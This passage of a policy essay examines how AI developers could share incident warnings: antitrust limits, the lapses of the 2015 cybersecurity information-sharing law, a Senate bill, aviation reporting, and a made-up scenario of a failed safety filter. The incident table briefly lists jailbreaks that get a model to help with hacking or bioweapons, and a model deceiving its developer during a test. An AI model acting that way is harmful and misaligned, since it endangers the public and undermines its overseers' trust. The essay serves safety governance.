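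The easiest way to reduce the remaining doubt is to ask the Department of Justice in advance for a "business review letter", which states whether the department would challenge a plan. According to Just Security, these letters often take months. That is too slow during an incident, but developers could submit a standing contract long before one. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption for coordinated slowdowns but welcomed guidance of this kind. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

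A letter would not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. Congress would have to pass a law to prevent those suits, as it did for cybersecurity.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC declared that antitrust law should not obstruct the legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Some companies remained nervous, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the Act, companies do not break antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" with one another or with the government for cybersecurity purposes. Cyber threat indicators describe an attack or a weakness, and defensive measures are ways of countering one. For information that companies give to the government, the Act also preserves legal privilege and trade secrets, blocks freedom-of-information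 requests and bars regulators from using it in enforcement.

The Act's history shows that a legal protection can be as temporary as a pledge. The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it on 12 November until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, and it then lapsed again for a few days. A law signed on 3 February renewed it retroactively, and a stopgap later extended it to 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, had been blocking any long renewal that did not include his free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law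 stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Even if Congress renews it, the Act would cover only some AI incidents. CISA's official view is that information about AI qualifies only if it is a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. The U.S. Code (2020) defines the underlying threat as one to the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system, and excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms. The table applies these definitions to six kinds of incident. No court is known to have ruled on any of them.

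| Incident | Covered by the 2015 Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Very probably | They attack the confidentiality of stored information |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's computers | Very probably | The break-in threatens an information system |
| A jailbreak gets a model to help with hacking | Probably | The warning describes a method that threatens information systems |
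| A rival copies a model through thousands of false accounts | Unclear | This may be only a breach of the terms of service |
| A jailbreak gets a model to help with a biological weapon | Doubtful | The danger is to people, not to an information system |
| A model deceives its developer during a test | Doubtful | There may be no attack on any system |

The Act is therefore weakest for incidents that have the least to do with ordinary hacking, and CISA's playbook does not cover risks to human life. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share information about attacks, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he wanted Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks.

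The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026, would fill much of the gap. It covers information about six risks, including help with biological weapons and a reduced ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal. If sued, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security, and recipients would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information.

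The bill has two weaknesses as protection for someone sending a warning. It deals only with antitrust, so it would not stop a shareholder or customer from using the warning as evidence in a lawsuit. It also permits companies to agree to delay AI development after notifying the Department of Justice. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows how unwelcome that idea is to the current administration, so a bill covering only warnings might be easier to pass. If Congress does not act before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

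Legal protection could also let a careless company escape blame by confessing to its competitors. The terms can prevent this by protecting only the warning. Nobody could use the warning in court, but victims and regulators could still pursue the company over the incident with evidence they obtained elsewhere.

### What keeps people contributing in cybersecurity and aviation

Competitors in American industries, with banks among the first, began exchanging cybersecurity warnings through information-sharing centres in 1999, 16 years before the Act. Daniel said in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the Act lost its permanent status, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This suggests that established members keep sharing out of habit and because they need one another's warnings, while legal protection matters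 more to newcomers. However, this is one leader's impression, and the Act was out of force for only about six weeks before its first renewal.

Almost all members of an AI agreement would be newcomers. They would also have fewer chances to build the habit of sharing than cybersecurity companies, which face attacks every day and so exchange warnings far more often. Routine exchanges of near misses, which the Forum already encourages, would help build that habit, even if they are weak evidence of how a member would behave in a serious incident.

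The best-known confidential reporting scheme is in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set it up in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over in 1976 and still runs the scheme. It removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, which other authorities investigate.

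The aviation scheme supports two of the proposed terms, a neutral holder and a benefit for the person who reports. It is weaker evidence on serious incidents because pilots mostly report hazards and small errors. The secrets they give up are also rarely worth much to a competing pilot, whereas an AI developer would be reporting on itself as a company, with far more money at stake. Aviation does show that compulsory investigation and confidential reporting can coexist.

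AI has no full equivalent yet. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, and an opinion piece in SC Media argued that the plan depended on renewing the 2015 Act. CISA accepts voluntary reports on AI cybersecurity, but its scope is too narrow for many AI incidents. In June 2026 Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones, because trusted relationships already exist. That is a good reason to add binding terms to the Forum's agreement, but it doesn't justify leaving the agreement as it is. Meserole's own members would have to accept the stricter terms.

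### Objections to the whole arrangement

Sharing may spread dangerous knowledge. An account of how a safeguard failed also shows how to defeat it, and one careless employee could release it. Sharing at two levels of detail and deleting the information promptly reduce this risk, but sometimes the fix itself reveals the flaw. Models that anyone can download are a harder case because their developers cannot recall or repair the copies already in use. Telling such a developer how a shared safeguard fails could add to the danger and prevent little harm. The company holding the information should be able to withhold details for that reason, if it records the decision for auditors to review.

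A second worry, which the Forum shares, is that reporting laws will discourage firms from sharing information voluntarily. The contract should therefore state that a message to the holder neither counts as a report to the government nor replaces one. Legislators would have to agree, because a private contract can't change what a regulator may demand.

Developers that do not sign would still benefit, because they would learn from public warnings and could hire people who had seen the private ones. This is mostly good for safety, since a failed safeguard at a non-member can hurt just as many people, but it weakens the threat of exclusion. Members could give outsiders the short notice and the fix immediately, and keep the technical discussion and joint testing for themselves. Expulsion would then be a lighter penalty than in the model, so the deposit would have to be larger.

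The hardest objection to answer is that a mandatory rule might work better than a contract. A law would bind companies that refuse to sign, which are most likely to be the ones that most need binding. Its fines would also avoid the courts' reluctance to enforce contractual penalties. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred regulation because developers had "already proven" that they lacked the right incentives.

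But the existing laws direct reports to governments, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold. Legislators also struggle to update technical lists every year, and an American law would not bind a Chinese developer. The best arrangement seems to be a law that requires developers to warn others at risk and penalizes those that don't, combined with the contract, which would supply the list, the holder and the drills. The nuclear operators' institute gained much of its authority from a regulator in the background. Until such a law exists, the contract would still be worth having, but it would have weaker penalties and fewer members.

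### An invented incident

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, screen requests to their models with filters built from the same published design. One Monday, an engineer at Alder discovers that its filter has been letting through requests for dangerous help for eleven days. Birch's filter has the same fault. Cedar's does not, because Cedar changed the design last year, but Cedar doesn't know its filter is unaffected.

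**Hour 1.** Under an unenforced pledge, Alder's engineer tells a manager, who tells the lawyers. They ask whether calling a competitor could cause antitrust trouble and whether a customer could use the call in court, and nobody has the authority to answer quickly. Under the contract, the lawyers approved the form of the notice months ago. Alder suspends the filter and the service behind it, which starts the contract's countdown, and files a fingerprint of its incident record with the holder.

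**Hour 24.** If the firms have only a pledge, Alder has repaired its own filter but has not decided whether to tell anybody, and Birch is still exposed. Under the contract, Birch and Cedar have received a two-sentence notice through the holder. Birch's duty officer tests Birch's filter, finds the fault and suspends the filter without asking permission. Cedar confirms that it is unaffected.

**Day 3.** Under the pledge, Alder's executives, who have a product launch next week, decide to look into sharing after it. An engineer who thinks Birch should be warned tells a friend there that the filters are worth checking, but does not know what Birch should look for. Under the contract, the details are due, and Alder sends Birch the signs of misuse and the fix. Birch searches its records and finds one user who exploited the fault before the notice arrived. It closes the account and considers whether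 the law requires a report.

On day 30 under the pledge, an outside researcher finds the fault in Birch's filter and publishes a warning. Birch repairs it that day, about four weeks later than it would have under the contract. Alder says it found the problem recently, and nobody can prove otherwise. Under the contract, the holder has by then confirmed the repairs, closed the case and deleted the technical details. The holder's yearly figures will include one incident and two response times.

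This comparison favors the contract because it assumes that Alder obeys. A well-meaning Alder might call Birch in the first hour under either arrangement. But Alder could also cheat by recording the repair as a routine update and sending nothing. Then the researcher's warning on day 30 would let the holder ask for Alder's records, and Alder would lose its deposit if an auditor found the engineer's original message. If no researcher found the fault and no employee spoke up, the contract would fail just as the pledge did.

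### How the Forum's agreement scores

The scores below are based on the Frontier Model Forum's published descriptions of its agreement. "Not public" means the Forum may have such a term but outsiders cannot tell. Legal protection has to come mostly from Congress, so the members are not to blame for lacking it.

| Term | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Defined list of information | Met | Three categories, with examples and nine permitted uses |
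| Trigger that outsiders can observe | Unmet | Sharing is continuous and not a response to a defined event |
| Clock and end rule | Not public | No published deadline or closing rule |
| Binding contract with no right to change one's mind | Unmet | Members signed, but sharing is voluntary |
| Named recipients able to act | Met | Six companies, through the teams that work on the risks |
| Neutral holder of sensitive details | Not public | The Forum runs a confidential channel, but its members fund it and it does not say who stores the details |
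| Way to detect withholding | Not public | No published audit or check |
| Sufficient penalty | Unmet | A member may decline to share, and the Forum has announced no penalty |
| Legal protection for sharers | Unmet | The 2015 Act covers only some incidents, and its protections run to 11 December 2026 |
| Budget with regular drills | Not public | The Forum has staff and funding but has announced no drills |
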